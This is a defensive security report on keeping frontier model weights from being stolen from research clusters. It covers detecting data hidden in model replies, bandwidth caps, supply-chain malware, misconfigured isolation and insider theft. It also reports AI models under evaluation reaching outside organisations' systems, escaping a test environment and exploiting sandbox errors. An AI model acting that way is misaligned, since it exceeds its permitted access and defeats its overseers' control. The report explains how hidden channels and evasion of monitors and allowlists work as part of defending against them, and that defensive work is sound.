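Replies that carry hidden data can look like ordinary text, so a filter that searches for suspicious formats will miss them. Rinberg and colleagues developed a way to check whether the model produced each reply.

A language model writes by calculating the probability of each possible next token and then choosing one using a pseudo-random number. Anyone who reruns the same model with the same prompt and the same seed (the starting value for generating those numbers) should get nearly the same reply. A server that hides data in its replies has to choose some tokens to encode that data, and a rerun will usually produce different ones. One proposal is to do the reruns on a separate, trusted server. Small numerical differences between runs mean the checker has to tolerate some disagreement, so a thief can still hide a little data within that tolerance.

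Rinberg and colleagues report that their detector, tested on the open 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, cut the information a thief could get out to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be. That slows the theft more than 200-fold. In their example, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The slowdown has the same effect as dividing R by 200, so compression partly cancels it. If the thief could also shrink the copy 16-fold, the theft would take 12.5 days instead of 200. Because the two papers' findings have opposite effects on the time a theft takes, a defender needs a low cap on total traffic even with the checks in place.

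The paper gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract but 10⁻² per cent (0.01%) in the list of contributions. For every million honest items checked, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could investigate 100 by hand but would probably need another automatic filter for 10,000.

One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, which has since built something similar. In October 2026 Anthropic said it was running a prototype that checks whether outputs in its production traffic came from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic did not report how much the prototype would slow a thief.

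### Whether such checks work for research jobs

Rerunning works for model replies because an honest server could have sent only a narrow range of them for a given model, prompt and seed. A research job, however, can output almost anything, including a new version of the weights, a table of internal values or the results of newly written code.

Rerunning a researcher's whole fine-tuning job on a trusted machine could miss stolen weights hidden in the job's metrics. If a malicious package had hidden a slice of the weights there, the rerun would load the same package and could produce the same metrics. The two results would then match, because both runs followed the same code, including the instructions for the theft. Checking model replies avoids this problem because the checker uses its own trusted copy of a fixed program. Rerunning every fine-tuning job would also roughly double the computing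 power used.

The method should carry over to research jobs that mainly run a model, such as testing it on a fixed set of questions or generating text for later training. If researchers use a standard, trusted program and record the seed, a checker can treat the output like any other set of replies. The method would be harder to apply to experiments that change how the model picks its words, since the checker would need to trust the changed program too.

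For other jobs, the developer can limit how much data each one sends. If a job may send its tracker 100 four-byte values a second, it can send about 35 MB a day. A thief who filled every value with stolen data would need about five years to send 1 TB of weights, even after compressing them 16-fold. But a thief who tampers with a popular package may have code running in a thousand jobs at once. If all of those jobs could read the weights, together they could send 35 GB a day and finish in less than two days. So the developer needs a cap on the total as well as limits on individual jobs. Sending fewer values, or rounding them, reduces how much a thief can send, and makes little difference to a researcher who only wants to see whether the error is falling.

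### The dispute among RAND's experts

The experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report disagreed about whether bandwidth limits work and what they cost. Research published since then has not settled whether they work. There is now evidence that thieves can shrink their copies, but also a way to reduce how much data can be hidden in model replies. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about p, the daily chance of detection. Brown and colleagues simply assumed 0.1%, which gives a thief taking a full-size copy in the worked example a 37% chance of success. If p is 1%, that chance falls to 0.004%. Confidence in a cap therefore depends heavily on a number that no defender can measure directly. An internal attack team could roughly estimate p by staging thefts, but only for the methods the team thinks of.

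How much a bandwidth cap disrupts work depends on how much data the protected systems have to send out. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, sending one customer half an hour of AI-generated video takes about 1.2 GB, more than the whole daily cap in the worked example. A cluster that sends out only metrics and text could operate under that cap for years, but staff would have to ask for exceptions for occasional large jobs, such as sharing a data set with an outside partner. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general. Each permanent exception to a cap raises R for a thief who finds it.

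### Theft that a cap does not slow

Bandwidth limits protect weights only because weights are large, so they protect smaller models much less. A model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 60 GB. An attacker sending out 1 GB a day would need 60 days to steal it, or less than 4 days after compressing the weights 16-fold. Research clusters hold many models of this size, and some may be capable enough to be worth stealing.

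Bandwidth limits barely hinder the theft of code, passwords and research ideas. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, 100 MB of code uses a tenth of the allowance, and an access key uses a few dozen bytes. RAND pointed out that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize and leave with, and its 2026 study of research ideas added that these can leak through conversations or a visible screen.

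If a stolen key opens a cloud storage account that holds the weights, the thief may be able to download them from outside without passing through the capped network. Anthropic's February 2026 list includes two controls against this. One rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid, and the other prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.

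If ordinary software enforces a bandwidth cap, an attacker who takes over the machine running that software can raise or remove the cap. Enforcing it in hardware that the attacker cannot reprogram avoids this problem.

Physical theft avoids the network. Brown and colleagues excluded thieves who can plug a USB drive into the server. A 1 TB portable drive fits in a pocket and would take about 17 minutes to fill at 1 GB a second.

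## Malicious software dependencies

Attackers who write malicious dependencies usually know nothing about the clusters that will run them. Most of this code goes out through a public registry to thousands of organisations at once, so it looks for things almost every machine has, such as passwords, and sends them to a server the attacker set up in advance. Sandboxing and egress controls work well against such code, but much less well against code that uses a site the developer already permits or does its damage without sending anything.

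### How hostile code gets into a research job

Researchers choose only a few packages for a fine-tuning job, but each package depends on others, which have dependencies of their own. The list is long in machine learning because separate groups maintain the tools for calculating on GPUs, loading data, spreading a job over many machines and tracking results. If, for illustration, a job installs 200 packages and each has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, the chance of at least one malicious release that year is about 18%.

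People can also install a malicious package they have never heard of, because other software they use depends on it. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many companies' AI models in the same way. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that projects might have installed these versions indirectly, through agent frameworks and other tools that depend on the library.

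The simplest way to spread hostile code is to publish a new package under a misleading name. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, gets 700 to 800 new projects a day (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026), far too many for its staff to inspect. The LiteLLM attackers instead obtained a key that let them publish releases under the package's real name. Such code often steals more publishing keys from the developers who install it, and the attackers use those keys to tamper with other packages.

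Attackers can also get in through build tools, the programs that test, assemble and publish software automatically. LiteLLM traced the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes another attack on 21 October 2026, in which attackers used the accounts of three LiteLLM engineers. They used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it and the third to delete the records. Approval by a second person did not stop them because they controlled that person's account too.

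A model file can also carry code. Pickle, an older Python format for saved objects, can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file, so loading a downloaded model can be as risky as installing a package. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels. Scanners for hostile model files exist but raise false alarms. After an attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, scanners flagged several of the project's models. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that the scanners had reacted to an ordinary Python function and that the attackers had not used a model file.

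RAND scored two attack vectors that cover these routes: code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase, and intentional compromise of the machine-learning supply chain. Both score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. The 4 for OC3 means that an experienced criminal group has a 60–80% chance of making real progress against an average technology company, although RAND's experts disagreed widely about supply chain attacks. RAND also noted that the machine-learning supply chain score could change very rapidly.

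An attacker who doesn't care who the victims are can accept a much lower chance of success against each one. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in March.

### What five attacks took, and which control breaks each

PyTorch is a widely used framework for building and training models. Its daily test build depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project hosted on its own server. In December 2022 someone registered a package with the same name on PyPI, and Python's installer gave the PyPI version priority. PyTorch reported that anyone who used that installer to install the test build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the fake package.

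The code collected environment variables (settings a program receives at startup, often including passwords), the keys staff use to log in to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the user's home folder. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, so it could take passwords and scripts but not a frontier model's weights. It sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries through an outside DNS server. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator said they meant no harm and had deleted the data.

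The attack on Ultralytics two years later began with two proposed code changes whose names contained commands, which the project's build system ran. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker used the build system's cache to insert code into the first malicious releases, then published more with an old key that the project had not revoked. Three of the four releases installed a cryptocurrency miner. The fourth sent the machine's environment variables to a free service for testing web requests, where anyone can create a page that receives data.

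The Shai-Hulud worm spread in September 2025 through npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages. It searched for keys to cloud services and to GitHub, the main code-hosting site, and sent them to the attacker's server and uploaded them to a public GitHub page. Then it logged in to npm as the victim and added itself to the victim's packages.

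The malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March 2026 searched for cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords. They encrypted what they found and sent it to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that one version ran every time Python started, so installing it was enough to trigger the theft.

The same trick appeared on 17 November 2026 in two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) describes code that read the environment variables of up to 300 other programs on the machine and copied credential files, including those for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The code also requested new temporary credentials from Azure, though nobody has confirmed that Azure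 issued any. It sent what it collected to the same kind of web-testing page that the Ultralytics attacker used.

The table gives the likely effect of each control on a cluster that had it in place. The mirror in the table accepts only versions at least a week old.

| Attack | Strict mirror with a week's delay | Sandbox | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch test build, 2022 | Stops it | Hides the home folder, not the job's own variables | Stops the upload |
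| Ultralytics, 2024 | Stops it | Limits the miner's use of processors, not the theft | Stops the upload and the mining |
| npm worm, 2025 | Probably stops it | Hides credentials that the job does not need | Stops one upload; misses the other if GitHub is on the allowlist |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stops it | Hides credentials that the job does not need | Stops the upload |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, 2026 | Stops it | Hides other jobs' variables | Stops the upload, but perhaps not requests to the cloud's own login service |

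The sandbox column is the weakest, and the Ultralytics case offers some direct evidence for that. Schulz and colleagues could read what the attacker's testing page had received, and 45 of the 50 Linux runs they counted were inside Docker containers. The containers did not stop the code from reading its own environment variables, and the open network let it send them out.

### Unlisted servers and permitted platforms

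In four of the five attacks, the code sent stolen data only to servers that a research cluster has no reason to contact. Default-deny blocks all of these servers without anyone having to know their addresses beforehand. A blocklist, which permits everything except known bad destinations, would have been much less useful. CISA advised organisations to block the web-testing service after the npm worm, too late to help anyone affected by the Ultralytics attack nine months before. The security company Integrity360 says the attackers registered the address imitating LiteLLM's in the four days before that attack, so few blocklists could have included it.

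Attackers have since made their addresses easier to change. In October 2026 a malicious release of a toolkit from Tensorlake, a company that runs AI agents in sandboxes, could look up the current address of the attackers' server in a program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. The attackers could then move the server without publishing a new version, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). Moving the server doesn't help them against default-deny, because the new address is no more likely to be on the allowlist than the old one.

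Many clusters are likely to permit GitHub because research code often comes from there, and a filter by name would then let through the npm worm's upload to GitHub. The Ultralytics miner also came from GitHub. A developer can keep an internal copy of the code that researchers need and remove GitHub from the allowlist. If that is too disruptive, an inspecting proxy can permit downloads and refuse uploads.

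Hugging Face needs the same controls, and they matter more there. Developers are likely to allowlist it because researchers download open models from it. Anyone with an account can also upload model files of many gigabytes, so stolen weights would look like normal traffic to the site. If a developer has neither an inspecting proxy nor an internal copy of the models, the only egress control left against this theft is a cap on total outbound volume.

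### Stolen passwords and stolen weights

All five attacks could take credentials, and none of the incident reports describes a search for weights. Attackers seem to have gone after credentials even when they could have reached weights. They also got malicious code into releases of PyTorch Lightning, a framework for training models, where it could run in the process that holds the weights in memory. *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (OSV, 2026), the maintainers' advisory of 30 April 2026, reports signs of a credential harvester. Credentials are easy to sell or reuse and are on nearly every developer's machine, whereas few people who install a package have weights worth stealing.

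Credential files are too small for a bandwidth cap to stop their theft. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive stolen in the March LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of about 61 MB per domain. Sending 61 MB would use about 6% of the 1 GB daily cap in the previous section's example.

As the previous section described, a stolen credential can still lead to the weights if it opens the storage that holds them. So it matters which credentials hostile code would find inside a job. A sandbox can protect credentials in a way it can't protect the weights, because staff can leave most credentials out of the container. The job still needs a way to open its weights folder, but that can be a temporary credential that opens only that folder and works only from inside the cluster.

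The Microsoft attack targeted a gap in temporary credentials. If a job can request new ones at any time, so can any package inside it. Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system with this ability "is itself a credential". Replacing stored passwords afterwards does not cancel temporary credentials that the cloud service has already issued. Default-deny may not block the requests, because they go to the cloud provider's login service, which the cluster may need for ordinary work. Default-deny still stops the code from sending the new credentials to the attacker, unless it can send them through a permitted site.

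### Mirrors, fixed versions and delays

An internal mirror lets the developer block a bad package before it runs, but its value depends on how it admits new versions. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs were "unpinned", meaning the installer fetched the newest version each time. A mirror that admits new versions without review would have fetched the malicious version for those users.

Fixing exact versions closes most of this gap. A lock file lists the version and checksum of every package in a job. The checksum is a short code calculated from the package file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose checksum differs. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack because that image used fixed versions. In October the attackers put their code into the Docker image as well. For more than two hours, labels such as "latest" and "main-stable"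 pointed to the malicious build, so anyone who requested a label instead of a specific image could have received it.

Research clusters run so many jobs that even a short exposure matters. At the daily rate of Meta's previous cluster, about 3,700 jobs would start in the 2 hours and 32 minutes that the malicious March versions of LiteLLM were available. Each job that installed the newest version would be infected. A developer can avoid this by building and testing one container and using it for many jobs.

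Pinned versions eventually have to be updated, and a delay makes that step safer. PyPI recommends dependency cooldowns, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days (its example is three days), so that other people can find malicious releases first. Judging by the cases where the timing is known, three days is usually plenty.

| Malicious release | How long it was available | Would a three-day delay have avoided it? |
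|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework, second release | About 8 minutes | Yes |
| Tensorlake toolkit | About 11 minutes to detection | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, first release | 31 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx, a package for phone services, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
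| Ultralytics, December 2024 | More than 12 hours | Yes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | Not for its last two days |

The Microsoft times come from TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, which estimated about 150 downloads for the two releases combined. LiteLLM gave a shorter time for the March attack, about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine itself and Integrity360 dates the discovery to 69 minutes after the first upload.

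Some of these times also reflect luck. The March malware had a bug that made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and Trend Micro reports that people noticed it because of the crashes. Without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for days. Waiting to install new releases protects a developer only if someone else scans them or falls victim to them in the meantime.

Attackers can also hide malicious code from the people checking for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes a campaign that the security firm Island disclosed on 2 December 2026, 68 days after it began. The attacker split the malicious code between pairs of packages from separate accounts and encrypted it. The key was the name of another piece of software that a real project would usually have loaded, so a scanner that tested one package alone did not detect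 the code.

Packages from the campaign had been on PyPI for at least two weeks and were still there when Island published, so a delay of three days or a week would not have caught them. They were obscure utilities with at most a few hundred downloads each, and a strict mirror would probably have excluded them unless a researcher asked for them. A reviewer could easily have approved such a request after a clean scan. Island recommends testing new packages together with common libraries, which makes the test more realistic but cannot cover every combination.

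Delays also hold back security fixes. PyPI suggests pairing them with a scanner for known vulnerabilities, and two common update tools skip the delay for security updates by default. Delays had another weakness until July 2026, because attackers with a stolen publishing key could still add a new file to an old release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison (2026) quoted. A mirror can keep serving a bad version after the public registry removes it, and CISA told organisations to search their stored copies for the npm worm.

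### Damage that needs no connection

Malicious dependencies can do harm even on a cluster with no outbound network access. LiteLLM's bug crashed machines without using the network. The Tensorlake malware included code that could wipe the victim's home folder if the victim cancelled a stolen GitHub key. Checking the key requires a connection to GitHub, but deleting files doesn't, so other malware could use a trigger that works offline. A sandbox limits the deletion to folders the job can write to, which is a good reason to give each job its own output folder and read-only access to everything else.

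Tampering with results is harder to notice. A malicious package in the fine-tuning job could alter the training documents, change test scores, or adjust the new weights so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs. If the package alters a safety test, staff may conclude that a dangerous model is safe. The incident reports describe nothing like this, and whoever wrote the package would need to understand the research. RAND's scores don't cover tampering either, because RAND analyzed only theft and excluded the poisoning of training data.

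Neither sandboxing nor egress controls detect a malicious package tampering with a job's results, because the job is authorised to write them. A developer could check for tampering by repeating important experiments with separately chosen packages, since a rerun with the same ones could repeat the tampering. This is expensive, so a developer would presumably do it only for results that affect decisions such as whether to release a model.

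Tampering can also carry hostile code into other jobs. If the fine-tuning job saves its new model as a pickle file, code hidden in that file runs in the next job that opens it, possibly with access to more valuable weights. The packages that Island found left a startup file that remained after they were uninstalled and could affect any later program using the same copy of Python. Saving models in a numbers-only format blocks the first attack, and deleting each job's software environment when it finishes blocks the second.

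### How much of the threat remains

On a cluster with a strict mirror, a week's delay, default-deny and narrow temporary credentials, at least two controls would have had a good chance of stopping each of the five attacks. That is strong protection against attackers who write one piece of malware for everyone, and it should push the odds for OC1 and OC2 attackers well below RAND's scores, which are for a victim without such controls. Paulsen claims that with similar controls a malicious package has "very little to steal and nowhere to send it", which seems about right for most software companies. In a fine-tuning job, however, a malicious package always has the weights to steal, and it can send them out if the allowlist includes a site that accepts uploads.

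An attacker who wanted one developer's weights would write different code. It might stay dormant on other networks, as the code Island found did outside real projects, and send data to a permitted site instead of a new server. The incident reports describe the separate parts of such an attack, but none describes a complete one. Some publishers of malicious packages may have the resources to attempt it. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon links the surge in attacks on open-source software to a North Korean group. The most important controls against such attackers are the cap on total outbound data and the rule that only jobs that need the weights can read them.

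The cluster's controls also don't protect against malicious software that staff install elsewhere. Tensorlake's product is itself a sandbox, but developers install its toolkit on their own computers and servers, outside that sandbox, and the malicious version ran during installation. OpenAI was similarly affected in May 2026, when a relative of the npm worm spread through TanStack, a common JavaScript library. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that attackers reached its production systems or intellectual property. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the malware ran on two employees' devices and took limited credential material from internal code repositories that those employees could open. The devices were in OpenAI's corporate environment, where restrictions on research jobs would not have applied.

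## Careless staff and misconfigured isolation

Staff can expose weights by accident. They may send a file to the wrong place, leave a copy or a password where outsiders can reach it, or misconfigure the isolation. Default-deny egress rules stop many misdirected files but do little about exposed copies and passwords. Errors in the isolation are harder to catch, because a sandbox or firewall that has stopped working can still appear to work.

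### Data sent to the wrong place

Suppose a researcher tries to upload her fine-tuned model from the cluster to the file-sharing site she uses at home, so that a colleague can try it. If the site is not on the allowlist, the upload fails, and she asks how she is supposed to share the file. Default-deny egress is much more effective against her than against a thief with the same access, because she isn't trying to steal anything and has no reason to look for a way around the block.

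A blocklist stops only the mistakes someone foresaw. RAND mentions millions of emails meant for the US military, whose addresses end in .mil, that went to Mali's .ml domain instead. Few security teams would have thought to block Mali, but a mail server that sent sensitive messages only to approved domains would have refused them all. RAND uses the case to argue that developers should enforce security rules in software rather than rely on staff to follow them.

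A bandwidth cap also works better against accidents than theft. Someone who uploads weights by mistake doesn't compress them first or spread the transfer over months. With a cap of 1 GB a day, a 1 TB upload would stall after 0.1% of the file, and the jump in traffic should set off an alarm.

The main gap is uploads to permitted sites. If the allowlist includes Hugging Face, a filter that checks only site names cannot distinguish a developer's private page from a public one, so a developer who uploads a model with the wrong privacy setting publishes it. An inspecting proxy that refuses uploads blocks both these accidents and uploads by malicious packages. Cluster controls also stop applying once staff copy a file to a laptop, where the office network's rules apply instead.

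### Copies and credentials left exposed

Default-deny egress rules check only connections that start inside the cluster, so they don't stop an outsider who finds an exposed copy in cloud storage or a thief with a stolen storage key.

In 2023, AI researchers at Microsoft were found to have exposed 38 TB of confidential data through a link to Azure storage. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it open the files. According to RAND, the token covered more data than intended. The exposed files included backups of employees' workstations, with passwords and keys, and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

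RAND's summary does not mention frontier model weights, but 38 TB could hold 38 copies of a 1 TB model. Moving that much data out of a cluster capped at 1 GB a day would take more than a century, but the link bypassed any such cap. Storage that accepted connections only from the developer's own network would have blocked outsiders even if they had a valid link. Links that expired quickly and opened only one file would have limited the damage.

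Training and research leave behind many copies of the weights. A training run that saves a 1 TB copy every six hours for 90 days produces 360 copies, and staff have to delete the ones they don't need. RAND also lists backups and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. The security team may not know these exist.

A stray copy of the weights can also defeat a sandbox. Many research jobs mount a shared folder for temporary files. If someone leaves a copy of the weights there, every job that mounts the folder may be able to read it, including jobs that staff deliberately denied access to the weights. A malicious package in any of those jobs could then read the weights too.

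RAND scored how feasible it is for each category of attacker to exploit such mistakes at an average technology company:

| Weakness | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration, or a security rule that nobody put into effect | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra, less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Misconfigurations and extra copies have the same scores up to OC3. At OC4 and OC5, the chance of exploiting a misconfiguration stays at 40–60%, while the chance of exploiting an extra copy rises above 80%. RAND does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that even a skilled attacker cannot exploit a configuration error that isn't there, and simple scanning tools already find many of the errors that face the internet. Almost every organisation has extra copies, so success depends on finding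 and reaching one. A hundred people with a year to spend can search backup systems, test machines, suppliers and discarded disks. These places become more attractive targets as the developer improves protection of the main copy.

Developers can address this by keeping fewer copies of the weights and searching for unauthorised ones. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, weights stay off laptops, and the developer either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Each authorised copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people are able to make one. A search that compares checksums would find exact copies but miss a fine-tuned or compressed version. Searching for very large files of numbers would catch more but raise more false alarms.

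Exposed credentials are the easiest of the three for amateurs to exploit, with a 40–60% chance even for OC1. Staff often leave keys in code. RAND cited an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret such as a key or password. At that rate, a team making 200 commits a day would expose about one secret daily. GitHub's users include many hobbyists, so a professional team may do better. Private repositories limit who can read an exposed secret, but the malware that reached two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026 took credentials from such repositories. Scanning each commit before the repository accepts it catches many keys, and temporary credentials limit how long the others remain useful.

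### What breach surveys can and cannot show

Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes a widely quoted survey of data breaches. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from CIS, a non-profit that promotes its own list of security controls, reports that 62% of breaches in the latest edition involved a "human element". Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) put the figure at around 60% a year earlier.

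The 62% covers more than carelessness, because it includes people whom attackers tricked and accounts whose passwords they used. A chart from the 2025 edition, which the security vendor DomainTools reproduced, shows credential abuse at 32% and errors at 14%.

Verizon (2026) reports that software vulnerabilities have overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way in, at 31% of breaches, for the first time in the survey's 19 years. Another 2026 figure, from CIS, puts credential abuse at 39% of breaches, but it covers every step of the attack, while Verizon's covers only how a breach began. An exposed key on a research cluster can therefore matter even if the attacker got in through a software flaw.

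The survey also gives some idea of which errors are common in health care. Becker's Hospital Review lists the most frequent as sending data to the wrong recipient, losing devices, and misconfiguration such as opening a data store to the internet. The proportions probably differ for research clusters, which don't send out patient records all day as hospitals do.

These figures cover breaches that someone noticed, in data from before November 2025, and the companies that publish them sell or promote the remedies. None of the figures measures the rate of mistakes on a research cluster. They are better evidence that ordinary errors persist year after year than of how likely a given developer is to lose its weights.

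### Why nobody notices broken isolation

An overly loose firewall rule causes no complaints, unlike an overly strict one, which users report quickly because their jobs fail. A fine-tuning job runs normally under the loose rule, and the researcher has no reason to suspect that the job could also reach the whole internet.

An engineer can easily open a connection to fix an urgent fault and forget to close it, or add machines to the cluster without applying the firewall's rules to them. A firewall that filters only IPv4, the older of the internet's two address formats, leaves an open path for any machine that also has an address in the newer format, IPv6. A container started with the host's network settings has the host's connections, regardless of the policy for containers.

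Even networks built to be completely separate develop unintended paths to the internet. Many classified US networks run automatic tests for internet connectivity. One expert told RAND that unintended communications happened about 300 times a year on such networks, though RAND does not specify whether the figure covers one network or many. It suggests that air gaps need regular checking, and that operators who don't check probably have similar faults they don't know about.

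### The disclosure of 30 July 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an isolation failure that lasted for months. Anthropic had been testing its models' hacking skills in environments run by an outside partner, Irregular. It believed these environments had no internet access and told the models so in their instructions. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments were connected to the live internet without either company knowing.

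The result was unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest incidents date from April 2026. Anthropic began checking its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment by exploiting a zero-day. It found all three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The first incident therefore went unnoticed for between 85 and 114 days. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not detected anything themselves.

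Anthropic needed only a day to find the incidents once it looked, which suggests that the evidence was already in its records. But only six of the 141,006 test runs in the review were part of the incidents. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that before the incidents it generally reviewed only a sample of such records. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Trying to open an outside connection from one of the affected machines would have revealed the fault immediately, whether or not any model had used it.

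The case is indirect evidence about research clusters. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents and the test environments had no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the open path did not put its weights at risk. Still, the mistake was an ordinary one, since two competent organisations each had a false belief about a network setting and neither tested it. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

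Anthropic said in its August follow-up that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It also reported misconfigured sandboxes in its internal tests. Models had used some of these errors, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The company did not say how many errors it found or how long they had existed.

In early April 2026, Anthropic had started a company-wide security programme that included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The programme ran during the same months as the incidents, but Anthropic says it missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A developer's default-deny rule has no effect on a contractor's network, and a security team can easily leave such networks out of its checks.

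### Testing isolation from inside

Reading the firewall's settings shows what the rules are, but not whether traffic actually goes through the firewall. Scanning the cluster from the internet shows what outsiders can reach, but not what a job can send out. The direct check is to run a harmless program where a research job would run and have it try to get data out. One way to do this is:

1. The developer sets up a server outside its network, together with a domain name that nobody else uses.
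2. A small test job starts on the cluster's ordinary machines, in the same kind of container and with the same rights as a research job.
3. The job tries every route it can: direct connections in both address formats, a DNS lookup under the developer's unused domain, requests through the proxy and the package mirror, and an upload of dummy data to a permitted site under an unfamiliar account.
4. The job also makes one connection that the rules allow. If that fails too, the test itself is broken, and the silence of the other routes proves nothing.
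5. The outside server and the unfamiliar account alert the security team if anything arrives.

The outside server is necessary because a blocked reply can look like a blocked request. A DNS query may leave the cluster even if no answer comes back, so the test job would record a failed request although the data had already left.

RAND recommends a version of this that some specialists call blue-dye testing, in which software inside the protected environment continually tries to contact a point on the internet. RAND places this measure in the SL4 benchmark, which seems late. By its own rule for placing defences, checks for misconfiguration should start at SL1, because that weakness already scores 2 for OC1. Yet the SL1 benchmark has little more than a yearly internal review for such errors, and monitoring of critical security settings begins at SL2. Running the basic test for ten seconds before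 each of the 35,000 daily jobs on a cluster like Meta's old one would use only about 97 machine-hours a day.

RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a check that compares the software protecting the weights with a read-only reference copy, called a gold image. This catches settings that change over time, but it would miss an environment set up wrongly from the start, because the reference copy would contain the same error.

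How often to test the isolation depends on how fast an attacker could copy data out through an open path. At one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data centre, 1 TB leaves in a little over two hours. A daily test would have found a fault like Irregular's within a day instead of three months, but an attacker already on the cluster could take the weights between two tests. It is safer to test before each job that mounts the weights, as well as on a schedule, and to refuse to start the job if the test reaches the outside network. Similarly, Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to permit only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model.

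A test job tries only the routes its author thought of, so Anthropic also asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision. Partners should do this without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a successful escape does no harm. The model may find routes that nobody had listed, but finding none does not prove that the sandbox is sound. A bandwidth cap enforced by separate hardware still limits the loss if the firewall is misconfigured and testing misses the error.

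## Opportunistic insiders

An opportunistic insider is an employee with an ordinary account who deliberately takes company information because it is easy to take. They use the apps already on their computer and don't write their own tools. They often act around the time they resign, when they plan to start a new job or a company. Unlike insiders who administer the systems, they cannot switch the controls off.

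Two recent cases from the federal court for Northern California show how such thefts happen. Both concern documents or code, and neither the prosecutors in the first case nor the company in the second mentioned weights in describing what the engineer took.

### Google's supercomputer documents

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Prosecutors counted more than 1,000 files, which covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

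Google used software to monitor certain transfers and log uploads to services such as Google Drive. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that, according to prosecutors, copying material into Apple Notes and converting it to PDFs helped Ding evade this system. Presumably the new PDFs no longer matched the files that the software monitored.

Within a month of Ding's first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.

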